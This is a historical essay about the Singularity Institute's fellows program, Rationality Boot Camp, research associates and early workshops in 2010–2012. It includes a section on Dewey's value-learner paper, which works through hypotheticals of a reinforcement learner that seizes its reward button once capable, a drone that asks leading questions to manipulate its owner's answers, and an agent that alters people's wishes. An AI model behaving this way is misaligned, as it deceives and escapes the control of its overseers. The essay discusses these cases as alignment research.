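Expenses in 2010 were nearly $145,000 higher than the estimate in the interview, probably mostly because of the Singularity Summit. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that the Summit was the only source of program income in earlier filings, and the Institute told Karnofsky that the Summit made a slight profit. If the Summit cost about as much as it brought in, everything else cost about $486,000, close to the estimate of $500,000.

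The 2010 surplus would have paid for another 18 months of the fellows program at $15,000 a month. The Institute also told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for using more money, apart from possibly upgrading its living and working space. The Institute therefore probably did not end the fellowships for lack of money.

### Whether it "almost paid for itself"

According to the notes, the fellows program had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The notes include no donor names or amounts, and the totals in the filings combine gifts that came through the program with other gifts.

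For the claim to be true, the program would have had to bring in a lot of money. With ten fellows at $1,000 a month, it would have cost $120,000 in 2010, or $180,000 at the later rate. Peter Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year. If all of that arrived in 2010, other donors gave about $506,000, and the program would have had to bring in 24% to 36% of that $506,000 to cover its costs.

Former fellows could hardly have given that much themselves. Someone who earned $80,000 and gave away a tenth would contribute $8,000 a year, so covering the cost would take 15 to 23 such people. According to one former fellow, most fellows were students or unemployed, and those who, like Mike Blume, planned to earn money and donate were only starting their careers. The claim is more believable if one or two wealthy people decided to give after meeting the fellows or staying at the house.

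These donors might also have given anyway, since the Institute recruited fellows from LessWrong, whose readers already heard from it about existential risk and were more likely than most people to donate. The $15,000 a month does not seem to include the time that Salamon and other staff spent on applicants and guests. The program may well have recovered some of its costs, but without a list of donors there is no good reason to believe it recovered nearly all of them.

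### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky agreed with more of the Institute's case than most outsiders did. He thought that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk and that building a Friendly one first would be enormously beneficial. In a blog post the previous summer, GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But Karnofsky did not think the Institute was a good place to donate, and he explained why in the interview.

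He doubted that the Institute had the right team. He saw little that he considered impressive, meaning something that many people had tried to do and few had managed. He mentioned patents, commercially viable inventions and publications, and thought the Institute's papers were in philosophy and of questionable relevance. Friendly AI did not strictly require any of these things. But the Institute was asking donors to believe that its people had rare insight and were unusually rational, and he thought such people should be able to achieve something that outsiders could recognize. Trying to do so would also hold them accountable to something besides their own intuitions. Many accomplished people spoke at the Summit, he added, but few explicitly endorsed the Institute's ability to carry out its mission.

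The Institute answered that some did. Besides Thiel, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas, had found none, and was now a donor. It was also trying to publish in academic journals. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, so that the Institute could show its competence at something easier to judge.

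The Singularity Institute had little to show so far, partly because it had often changed direction. For example, the Flare programming language might have become impressive, but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted that this was a good reason to drop a project, but a donor could not easily tell from outside whether a group kept finding better problems or was unable to finish anything.

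The Institute and Karnofsky disagreed most about inventions. The Institute thought that publishing generally useful knowledge about AI could help someone else build an unfriendly AI first. Karnofsky suggested working in areas he considered harmless, such as speech recognition and translation, to bring in money and prestige. The Institute's caution looks more reasonable now than it did then, because in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation. This shows that translation was not a harmless area, but it does not show that the Institute could have made such a discovery, which Karnofsky doubted.

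Some people had told Karnofsky that he did not need to be convinced, because even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the project. He rejected this as a "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a huge payoff outweighs any improbability, and the Institute said that it did not rely on such arguments either. Salamon's argument to Blume had used a one-in-a-thousand chance, which is far from infinitesimal. The disagreement was about whether anyone had grounds for a probability that high, and Karnofsky wanted to see achievements before believing it.

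His objection applied more to the staff than to the visiting fellows, since even a talented volunteer will rarely produce a patent or a major paper in two months. Still, the program had been running for over a year, and nobody in the notes cited anything the fellows had done when Karnofsky asked for evidence of the Institute's ability.

Karnofsky followed up with Tallinn by phone on 10 May. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said he knew only a limited amount about the Institute's research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, since the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of it. Karnofsky still disagreed with the Institute's approach after the call. In a summary that *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes, he attributed their differences more to philosophy, such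 as how to act on low probabilities, and to intuitions about how people would use AI than to computer science.

### Rationality Boot Camp

Murray told Karnofsky that the "current incarnation" of the fellows program would end in March and that a boot camp would follow in June. The only explanation he gave in the notes or *Rationality Boot Camp* was that the Institute had learned a lot from the fellowships and wanted to try something different. When the Institute advertised a one-week course that spring in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, it still cited the old program as evidence that such visits could be fruitful.

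The plan for the camp suggests that Murray wanted more structure than the fellows had had in Santa Clara, where they chose their own projects and hours and some struggled with so much freedom. Participants in the camp would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures, do exercises and work out together, six days a week for ten weeks. Murray saw the camp as a first step toward the course a university would offer if it "actually wanted to teach you how to think". Participants would practice betting at the right odds and taking other people's information into account. They would also learn to draw, so that they would notice more detail and find out that they could pick up a skill that had seemed mysterious. Some would go on to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, to practice desert survival.

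Applicants had to have read at least some of Yudkowsky's Sequences. Murray wanted a mix of people who had been highly productive and people who were already good at forming accurate beliefs. He set a deadline of 8 April, interviewed candidates over Skype and planned to decide by the end of the month. The Institute paid for room, board and flights, as it had for the fellows, but expected to charge for later camps and offer scholarships. If about a dozen people came for two and a half months at $1,000 a month each, the camp cost around $30,000 plus whatever it paid the teachers, or about as much as two months of the fellowships.

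Readers were enthusiastic but worried about the length. One calculated that 11 hours a day, as in army training, would add up to

11 × 6 × 10 = 660 hours,

nearly 16 times the classroom hours of a standard college course. This reader advised the Institute to start with a week or two, which would reveal the problems cheaply and would let people with jobs attend. Several people with jobs wrote that they would love to go but couldn't. The organizers confirmed that the camp would be "definitely all-consuming", so it was even harder than a fellowship to combine with a career. A former fellow wrote that a friend had found the fellows not very practical or results-oriented, and wondered whether this was because so many were unemployed. If so, the camp was likely to attract the same kind of people.

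Another reader asked whether participants could refuse an exercise. The organizers had not decided, but were considering describing the activities in advance and giving everyone a fixed number of "outs".

Murray also promised to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training" by running A/B tests, in which different participants get different training and the organizers compare the results. The camp was too small for this, because with two groups of five, one group's average gain would have to exceed the other's by well over a standard deviation before anyone could rule out chance with much confidence, and few courses make that much difference. A commenter who knew about teaching said that school tests often fail to measure what people care about and that rationality is harder to test than mathematics, so someone could do well on every exercise and still lack the ability the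 Institute wanted. Thomas Colthurst had written about the same danger in his draft on Goodhart's law the summer before.

### What participants reported

The camp started on Wednesday 8 June, to judge by *The first four days* (2011), a blog post by a participant who lived in a house with ten others. The camp opened with an hour-long talk by Murray on meditation, followed by exercises such as noticing one's breath and classifying physical sensations as pleasant or unpleasant. The afternoon covered nonviolent communication, a method of describing observations and feelings without passing judgment. The participant was suspicious of the method because the presenter made strong claims for it and the participant could find little supporting research.

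On Thursday the group practiced rejection therapy, making requests that people would probably refuse in order to lose the fear of asking. The participant asked strangers to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three shops. The participant normally hesitated to bother a shopkeeper even to buy something, but found the exercise easy and fun, and so doubted that it was training the right thing. They also disliked that others were asking strangers for money, since they would not want people to do that to them.

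Salamon taught the sessions on rationality. In one game, everyone guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, explained their guess, and then guessed again after hearing the others. The aim was to learn what it feels like to change one's mind by the right amount. The participant thought they had changed their guesses too little, but the group did not keep proper records, so nobody could check. Keeping them would have been an easy way to collect the kind of data Murray had promised.

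In another game, pairs had to defend their guesses in a heated debate and notice how it felt to make excuses for a belief. The participant and their partner could not pretend to care about something they could look up on Wikipedia in seconds, but the participant later caught themselves making excuses about other subjects. The participant got more out of an exercise in giving the real reasons for a belief instead of the best arguments for it. Luke Muehlhauser's class on body language included staring into another person's eyes for 15 minutes. The participant looked away five times and was not convinced this was a useful skill.

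They were enjoying the camp overall and expected to benefit from living with bright people who wanted to learn, but doubted that they would learn much from the lessons. Salamon replied in the comments that it was better to try each exercise wholeheartedly before judging it, because she found it hard to change how she thought while wondering whether a course was silly. She wrote that if the camp worked, it would be because the participants shaped it themselves, and that the Institute was running it "mostly to learn how to run such programs".

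Her advice makes sense for someone learning a skill, but it makes the camp harder to evaluate, because a participant who tries everything with enthusiasm and then improves can't easily tell which lessons helped, or whether any did. Another participant, looking back later, remembered three to six hours of sessions a day, or between 180 and 360 hours over the ten weeks, much less than the 660 that had worried the reader in spring. The subjects included cognitive biases, fashion, cognitive behavioral therapy and starting a business. This participant used much of the material regularly, had become close friends with several of the others and seemed to be more successful than before, but did not know whether to credit the camp.

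The Institute planned a better test for the one-week mini-camp, held from 28 May to 4 June. It would survey the participants and a comparison group again after a year to see whether the participants had improved more. Murray had hoped to hold several boot camps a year if the first went well, but the shorter format lasted instead. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* begins its list of the organization's workshops with the two camps of 2011, and the workshops for which the Center later became known took only a few days.

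## Research associates, 2011–2012

In the summer of the Boot Camp, the Institute also tried supporting research without housing the researchers. It gave outside researchers the title of research associate, and they went on living and working where they were. Associates received no salary, but the Institute could pay for their travel to present academic work on its subjects at conferences. The program had started by 22 July 2011, when the Institute listed the launch among its recent achievements in its fundraising post *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011).

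A LessWrong reader asked whether associates got enough support to do research full time. They did not, and the Institute would have needed more money to provide it. The program's advantage was that it supported some extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels". If a conference trip cost $1,500 (an invented figure), sending eight associates on one trip each would cost $12,000 a year, less than the Institute was spending on the visiting fellows program every month in early 2011.

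The arrangement also suited experienced people who would not have given up a salary to become visiting fellows. Associates could keep their jobs, as one who worked at Google did. But the Institute had little say over what associates worked on or how much time they gave it.

### The associates in the strategic plan

In August 2011 the Singularity Institute published its *Strategic Plan* for the next year or so. The first of its three strategies was to solve open research problems in Friendly AI and related fields. To find people who could do this, staff would visit universities, get to know professors, and go to events such as the Math Olympiad. They would also recruit more associates and hire more researchers, both to work on these problems.

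If donations stayed level, the Institute would invite four to eight more associates in AI, decision theory and related subjects. It would need annual fundraising to grow by $500,000 to hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer program for successful young mathematicians and programmers, offer large prizes, and hold research workshops.

A year later, MIRI (2012) reported in its July newsletter that it had recruited several more associates and about a dozen remote researchers. It advertised the remote researcher position as a job people could do from anywhere. It credited the associates and LessWrong with progress in decision theory.

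The newsletter also invited readers to apply as visiting fellows and do research with the staff for short periods. The institute was therefore still using the title after the program in the shared house had ended. Jasen Murray, who had run that program, resigned at the end of summer 2011, as Luke Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The fellowships offered in 2012 seem to have been individual research visits.

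### Who the associates were

The Singularity Institute announced four new associates in its *December 2012 Newsletter*. The dates for earlier associates are less certain. The table includes Kaj Sotala because in 2012 Muehlhauser counted his papers with those of the staff and associates, but left them out of a separate count for staff. It includes Joshua Fox because the Institute thanked him by name when it praised the research of its staff and associates, and he was not on the staff.

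| Associate | When | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | By November 2012, probably from 2011 | Also a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by November 2012 |
| Joshua Fox | By September 2012 | Wrote papers on AI safety with Roman Yampolskiy |
| Kaj Sotala | Probably until September 2012, when he joined the staff | Visiting fellow in 2010 |
| Benja Fallenstein | Announced December 2012 | Mathematics student at the University of Vienna |
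| Marcello Herreshoff | Announced December 2012 | Mathematics degree from Stanford; twice a finalist in the US computing olympiad |
| Mihály Barasz | Announced December 2012 | Master's degree in mathematics from Budapest; worked at Google |
| Bill Hibbard | Announced December 2012 | Retired senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison |

Associates seem to have joined by invitation. The strategic plan used the word "invite", and when the Institute told supporters in July 2012 how to get involved, it asked for applications from interns, visiting fellows and paid researchers, but not from associates.

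The Institute already knew the work of the four associates who joined in December. Herreshoff had worked with it occasionally since 2007 on the mathematics of Friendly AI. He and Barasz had just spent a week on a research problem with Yudkowsky. Fallenstein had posted original work on LessWrong about logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical facts one could work out but has not, such as the millionth digit of pi. Hibbard had just won a $1,000 prize from the Institute for the best paper on AI safety at a conference in Oxford. Barasz was also one of eight donors who together put up $115,000 to match other donations that winter.

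The Institute gave the research associate title to people who had already started working on its problems on their own. This was much safer than Salamon's way of choosing people, which required judging strangers, but it was less likely to discover anyone new. Because the associates had begun this work before joining, what they did afterward is only weak evidence of what the program added.

MIRI still listed research associates on its team page after June 2017, including Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with Carl Shulman on arms races.

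### Dewey's value learners

The best-known early paper by an associate is Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011). He published it in the proceedings of the August 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence at Google, whose organizers selected 54 of 103 submissions. MIRI featured the paper in its *November 2012 Newsletter* and called Dewey a research associate. The program may have contributed little to the paper, because a draft was online by 25 April 2011, three months before the Institute announced the program's launch.

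Dewey studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to get as much reward as it can. He analyzed an idealized version based on AIXI, the model of an ideal agent to which de Blanc's theorem applies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the danger of reinforcement learning with a button that the programmers press whenever the agent does something they like. They hope the agent will learn what they want and do it, but it would get more reward by taking control of the button, a failure known as wireheading.

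Some invented numbers show when this becomes worthwhile. Suppose the agent has 1,000 days left, and that good work earns it an average of 0.6 points a day, or 600 in all. If it controlled the button, it could give itself a point every day. Suppose also that the programmers would switch it off after a failed attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is

1,000 × q,

which is more than 600 as soon as q is above 0.6. An agent with a 10% chance of success would keep working, and its programmers would see nothing wrong. The same agent would seize the button once it was capable enough, even though its goal had not changed.

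Guarding the button only lowers q. The programmers could build the button into the agent as a sealed box that calculates the right reward and punishes any attempt to open it. But an agent whose goal is to get high numbers out of the box still gains by defeating it if it can.

Dewey first replaced the reward with a utility function that assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations. The agent predicts the history each plan would lead to and evaluates it with its current function. If that function counts only useful work, 1,000 days of pressing a button are worth nothing, however many points the button produces. A plan to rewrite the function is unattractive for the same reason, just as Gandhi, in Yudkowsky's example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

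This leaves the programmers with the job of writing the function, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. Dewey therefore proposed a "value learner", an agent that is uncertain which utility function is the right one and treats its experience as evidence. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P1(h | past, a) × [Σ P2(U | h) × U(h)].

The outer sum is over possible complete histories h, and P1 is the probability of each history given the action and what has happened so far. The inner sum is over possible utility functions U, and P2 is the probability that U is the right one given everything the agent will have seen by the end of h. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

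*Value learners & wireheading*, a post about the proposal, uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone assigns equal probability to its owner wanting ham or cheese. Delivering the right sandwich has a value of 10, and delivering the wrong one has a value of 0. The drone can ask first, and the owner will answer truthfully, but the delay reduces the value by 1. If the drone guesses, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it asks, the answer identifies the right function before delivery, so the value is 10 − 1 = 9.

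The drone asks only because P2 depends on the whole history, including its owner's answer. If the drone judged its plans by its current beliefs, it would still give the sandwich its owner had asked for only a 50% chance of being the right one. Asking would then be worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the drone would guess.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning (2025)* shows that, under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure of its own values has a higher expected utility if it refines them before it acts. Dewey's agent must also find out what someone else values.

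### What the proposal leaves unsolved

The inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on the history, so it is a utility function. A value learner is therefore an agent with a fixed utility function that its programmers specify indirectly through the rule P2. They no longer have to list everything people care about, but they have to define exactly what counts as evidence of what people care about. A mistake in P2 is as dangerous as a mistake in a utility function they wrote directly.

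The drone shows how this can go wrong. Suppose cheese is available only from a distant shop, so that delivering it to someone who wants it is worth 4 instead of 10. Ignoring the cost of asking, a neutral question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Now suppose that a leading question ("Ham, as usual?") makes 90% of people answer "ham" whatever they want. If P2 takes every answer at face value, the leading question is worth

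0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

The drone would ask the leading question and learn nothing about its owner. Under a better rule, the probabilities would stay at 50% because the answer carries no information. The drone's best choice would then be to deliver ham, for an expected value of 5, so the neutral question would be the better one to ask.

Armstrong (2015) studied this kind of manipulation in *Motivated Value Selection*. An agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it interferes with the learning. Armstrong found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but noted that this may be too restrictive and that nobody yet knew how to build such agents in general.

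Even an agent that draws the right conclusions from what people want might change what they want. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. People who had taken it would be very easy to satisfy, so an agent might give it to everyone. The programmers could tell the agent to count only the wishes people had before it interfered, but then it would also ignore people who changed their minds for good reasons.

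The agent must also be able to recognize a person. If its software identifies people correctly only in most situations, the agent might find something that the software mistakes for a satisfied human, which would be wireheading again. And researchers would have to decide what they mean by human values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argued that the standard concept of preference is not enough and proposed treating values as mental representations that encode how the brain evaluates things. This could help programmers decide where to look for evidence, but it does not settle what an agent should do when people's values conflict.

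A more technical difficulty is that some of the hypotheses in AIXI's beliefs predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter compare two ways of evaluating such a history. One treats the end of the predictions as a chance that the agent dies, and the other treats it as complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent may well choose different actions depending on which is used.

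When Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of Dewey's draft to an online discussion group, another member, Curt Welch, complained that Dewey had written a paper about reinforcement learning machines without using the term or mentioning any work in the field. The published abstract discusses reinforcement learning by name, so Dewey had dealt with at least part of this objection by August. On LessWrong, a reader who ran a website about similar designs thought that Dewey's agent with a fixed utility function was the same as their own, but that the value learner went beyond it.

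Institute staff members Muehlhauser and Louie Helm took up the distinction in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Citing Dewey, they explained that they used the term advanced AI to mean an AI with a utility function that values states of the world, rather than a reinforcement learner, which might hijack its own reward.

### Counting the papers

In 2012 Muehlhauser announced in *Three new papers on AI risk* that the Institute's research fellows and associates had eight peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year, compared with five from 2000 to 2011. Yudkowsky had written four of the earlier five, and Dewey had written one. Of the eight new publications, four were by staff, two by Sotala, and two by Fox and Yampolskiy. A commenter described Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, as a former visiting fellow.

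Journals and publishers then delayed half of the eight papers into 2013, but four others appeared in 2012, so the total stayed the same.

| | Staff | Associates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2000–2011 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Expected for 2012 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Published in 2012, by Muehlhauser's later count | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The last row overstates the staff's contribution. Three of their four papers were by Sotala, whom the Institute hired only in September. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* mentioned two of them as work he had already done that year. If those two are counted with the associates' papers, people without a salary from the Institute wrote six of the eight.

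The associates' row has a similar problem. Hibbard wrote two of their papers for the Oxford conference in December, probably before he became an associate, since submissions were due on 31 August. An institute that counts its associates' papers can raise its total without any more research by giving the title to someone who already publishes. Still, even without Hibbard's two papers, 2012 was a better year than the earlier ones, with six papers compared with the previous five.

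Muehlhauser counted only peer-reviewed work, which was a small part of what the Institute produced. The Institute said it had published more than 30 papers by the end of 2012. The five he counted include none from 2009, although Shulman and that summer's guests had presented several of that year's papers at academic conferences.

Sotala's third paper that year, a peer-reviewed study written with Armstrong, analyzed 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive. It concluded that many forecasters, no matter when they were writing, expected AI in 15 to 25 years. The Institute later added a note to its announcement of the paper, warning that the findings were based on an error in the dataset.

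In the machine ethics papers of 2009, Shulman and his co-authors had wanted the field to draw on moral psychology. Yampolskiy and Fox, in their papers on the same subject, thought it was a mistake to treat machines as moral agents or give them rights. They proposed a science of "safety engineering" for AIs that provably keep human-friendly values as they improve themselves, and recommended boards to review AI research. A commenter objected that such boards would slow down the researchers who obeyed them and let others get to the technology first, and asked who would make sure the regulators could be trusted. Shulman had considered the same difficulty for treaties between countries.

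In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser repeated the comparison with all past years but added that some papers had slipped into 2013. The strategic plan had made public research the top priority, and he thought the Institute had done very well on this measure.

### Wei Dai's criticism

In November 2011, the month Muehlhauser became executive director, Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, complained that years of community-building had not produced even one full-time Friendly AI researcher. Pointing to the number of papers published could not answer this criticism.

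The Institute's documents support him. According to its plan of that August, Yudkowsky still had to finish his books on rationality before he could "return to Friendly AI research". The following July, the Institute said he was planning new articles after a long break from the subject, during which he had helped build the movement. The associates did not make up for his absence from this research because the program could not support anyone full time.

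Money was part of the reason, but the 2010 surplus would have paid a researcher $50,000 a year for more than five years. The Institute could have hired one if it had found the right person and considered the hire urgent enough.

The Institute's reluctance to publish may also have made it harder to find such a person, because outsiders could not easily build on work they had not seen. In a discussion of the associates program, one LessWrong reader agreed that publishing might bring an unfriendly AI closer, but thought it could also "give the world a chance where it had none". The reader argued that secrecy did more harm than good if the problem was too hard for the Institute to solve alone in time. The reader thought it likely was too hard, given how little the Institute had produced in ten years, and saw no reason to share Yudkowsky's belief that the solution was only a handful of insights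 away. Paying associates to present at conferences was a step toward more openness.

In September 2012 the Institute hired two full-time researchers. Alex Altair, in Berkeley, was to make the study of Friendly AI more mathematically rigorous and was writing a paper on decision theory. Sotala, in Helsinki, worked on strategy for reducing AI risks. Altair's job was close to what Dai had complained was missing ten months earlier.

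That December, Muehlhauser used the Singularity Institute's newsletter to defend the years of community-building. He wrote that they had been necessary to find supporters and potential researchers, and summed up the result as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." In his view, enough qualified people were now available, and the Institute only had to be able to afford them. This is a reasonable answer to Dai if the community had supplied those people. Fallenstein's work on LessWrong is some evidence that it had. Herreshoff is a less clear case, because he started working with the Institute in 2007, before LessWrong existed.

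### A week of mathematics

From 11 to 17 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Barasz and Paul Christiano met at the Institute's headquarters in Berkeley to work on a single problem in the mathematics of Friendly AI. Christiano had been a main organizer of a summer camp for young mathematicians that August. The Institute mostly wanted to test its ideas about the best team size and to find out whether the problem was tractable. It thought there was only a small chance of a significant result in one week.

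The four got a result that, by their own estimate, would be worth one to three papers if they published it. They had spent 28 person-days on it, less than a third of what a single visiting fellow could spend at the house in three months. That figure excludes the time to write the papers and the years Yudkowsky had already spent on such questions. Still, no group of fellows had reported anything comparable from so short a time.

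The Institute did not say at first which problem the meeting was about. Timelines lists it as the first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, which suggests that the problem involved agents that reason about their own reasoning. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about a problem of this kind, asking how an agent can trust a future version of itself without predicting everything that version will do.

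*Embedded Agency* describes two ways an agent can go wrong in trusting its future self. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem and becomes inconsistent. An agent that trusts its future self without such a reason can put things off forever. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it concludes that it can wait because it will press the button tomorrow, so it never presses it. The solutions known by 2019 worked only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that stops looking once it finds an option that is good enough.

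The workshop avoided several weaknesses of the earlier programs. The visiting fellows had applied from outside and mostly chosen their own projects. The associates worked alone or with one co-author, around their jobs and studies. The four workshop participants were invited, already knew the mathematics and had a specific problem to solve together. Barasz could take part without leaving Google for more than a week. But the format was useless for training beginners, and it depended on the Institute already knowing whom to invite.

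The Institute's 2011 plan listed workshops among the things it would do if its fundraising grew by $500,000. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and set aside most of the proceeds for a future Friendly AI team. The workshops continued in 2013, beginning with a three-week meeting in April and week-long ones in July and September.

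## What the participants did afterwards

Most of the Institute's interns and visiting fellows left little public record of their later careers. Fifteen can be followed under their full names, some for only a few months and one up to 2026. Seven of the fifteen later worked on AI risk, five of them at the Institute.

### Joining the staff

Luke Muehlhauser rose fastest, going from intern to researcher to executive director within nine months of first contacting the Institute, as he recalled in a video for LessWrong readers. Early in 2011 he was living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't "special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow". Louie Helm, who had been volunteering for the Institute since at least the previous spring, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply.

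He may not have been a visiting fellow in the strict sense. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011, the month after the fellowships in the shared house ended. In the video he described himself as a former intern and a former visiting fellow, and an appeal to donors that summer also called him a visiting fellow. The Institute seems to have used the title for anyone who came to volunteer for a few months, so it makes sense to count him.

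One of his first projects was the Institute's first strategic plan, after staff had abandoned all their earlier attempts at a strategy. He spent more than a hundred hours on the plan, working with everyone in the organization, and the board ratified it.

In its summer appeal, the Institute asked donors to help it hire Muehlhauser, and to write his name on their checks if they liked the idea. It hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer. When he became executive director that November, a LessWrong reader asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had recently been an intern. Muehlhauser thought only the speed of his promotion was odd. He said the Institute did not require people to "pay their dues", and that its leaders put people wherever they could do the most good.

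The speed also shows how few people the Institute had to choose from. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, it had four full-time employees in February 2011. Muehlhauser admitted that the research team "took a hit" when he was promoted and stopped being a researcher. He estimated that the conceptual work was already done for 30 to 40 unwritten papers. After more than two years of bringing in volunteers, the Institute still did not have enough people who could turn its ideas into papers.

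Muehlhauser changed his mind about academic journals during his stay. In March 2011, before his internship, he argued on LessWrong that the Institute should publish in mainstream journals to gain credibility with donors and other researchers. A few weeks after arriving, he thought this was usually a mistake, because journals delayed a paper by four months to two years, much of an author's work went into polishing after acceptance, and more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts. He still wanted some journal papers, and in 2012 he cited the number of peer-reviewed publications to show donors how much the Institute had improved.

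Muehlhauser kept up some research as director. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from those years, mentions papers in progress on recent advances in AI and on proposals for dealing with superhuman AI. At the start of 2013, however, he moved the Institute's focus from strategy to technical research. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records the reasons he gave in an October 2013 discussion with Holden Karnofsky and two AI researchers. He said that nobody else seemed likely to do the technical work, that it attracted stronger thinkers, and that academics took more interest in it. Other groups had also taken over much of the community-building that the Institute once did.

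In 2015 Muehlhauser left for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, where he later worked on AI policy grants. Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy when Muehlhauser joined, had told the Institute in 2011 that he doubted it had the right team.

Helm was at the Santa Clara house by May 2010 and was probably a visiting fellow that year, although the accounts of his work describe him only as a volunteer. He became the Institute's director of development at the end of summer 2011, after volunteer work that Muehlhauser called significant. In October 2013 Yudkowsky named him as one of three people running administration and organizing workshops.

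Carl Shulman joined the staff at the same time as Helm and Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser described Shulman's earlier papers, including the 2009 one on arms control, as volunteer work, so Shulman was probably an unpaid guest in the summer of 2009. By December 2012 the Singularity Institute was calling him one of its researchers and reporting on his talk at a conference in Oxford, where he had asked whether people could use copies of human brains that they did not trust to make copies that they could trust.

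Peter de Blanc went from visiting fellow in 2009 to research fellow by February 2011. In that role he received room and board, plus a stipend equal to half of Anna Salamon's salary. He was still working on AI then, and had submitted a paper to that year's conference at Google.

The Institute hired Kaj Sotala in September 2012, two years after his fellowship. He continued to work on the subject after 2012 and published his paper on defining human values in 2016.

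Amy Willey, who started as an intern just after the 2009 summer program, was the institute's chief operating officer by early 2011. Jasen Murray, who managed the fellows, resigned at the end of summer 2011 to pursue a business opportunity related to making people more effective, which had also been one of his main interests in running the Boot Camp.

### Research and grantmaking elsewhere

Katja Grace has the best-documented later career of any visiting fellow. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, a biography from her time as a student at the Australian National University, lists past visits to the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, without dates.

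The same biography describes her work on the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents most planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space. The question is how much of the filter humanity has already passed. The fellows were thinking about the filter in early 2011 as part of the Fermi paradox.

Some invented numbers show how reasoning about observers bears on it. Suppose one planet in a billion produces a civilization that spreads through space. Perhaps only one in a billion gets as far as we have, and all of those succeed. Or perhaps one in a thousand gets this far, and only one in a million of those succeeds. Astronomers would see the same empty sky in both cases, but civilizations at our stage would be

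(1/1,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 1,000,000

times as common in the second. The self-indication assumption is a rule that gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers in our position it predicts. Someone who started with even odds and followed this rule would end up a million to one in favor of the second case, in which almost all the danger lies ahead.

Many people distrust the rule because it favors almost any theory that fills the universe with more observers. Grace argued that the conclusion does not depend on the rule, because two rival ways of reasoning also imply that the future part of the filter, which includes existential risks, is larger than we would otherwise think. Salamon had offered this kind of reasoning as a subject for new fellows in December 2009. It is unclear whether Grace took it up at the Institute or was already working on it when she arrived.

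Katja Grace later turned to forecasting AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, listed her as a research associate at MIRI and recommended $49,310 for her project AI Impacts (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Katja Grace*). The project asked when AI would be able to do almost everything a person can, what would happen then, and how to make it go well. By the time of her 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, she had surveyed AI researchers about when they expected superhuman AI, collected data on how quickly AI tends to progress, and looked for weak points in the arguments that AI could be catastrophic (AXRP 2021, *10*).

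Grace's survey was similar to The Uncertain Future, which the summer interns of 2009 had worked on, but it asked a large number of researchers for estimates instead of having users make their own. Her organization, AI Impacts, also helped correct the 2012 paper on AI predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Sotala, another former fellow, by publishing the details of the dataset error behind it.

In August 2026, Katja Grace's website still described her as a researcher on the future impacts of AI and a co-founder of AI Impacts. She co-wrote one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017, and *Time* magazine has named her among the 100 most influential people in AI.

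Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom a LessWrong commenter remembered as a former fellow, also worked on AI risk outside the Institute and had an academic career.

Like Muehlhauser, research associate Daniel Dewey joined Open Philanthropy in 2015. Dewey went there to work on grants for reducing the risks of advanced AI. He had drafted his paper on value learners before the associates program began, so he was already working on AI risk when the Institute made him an associate.

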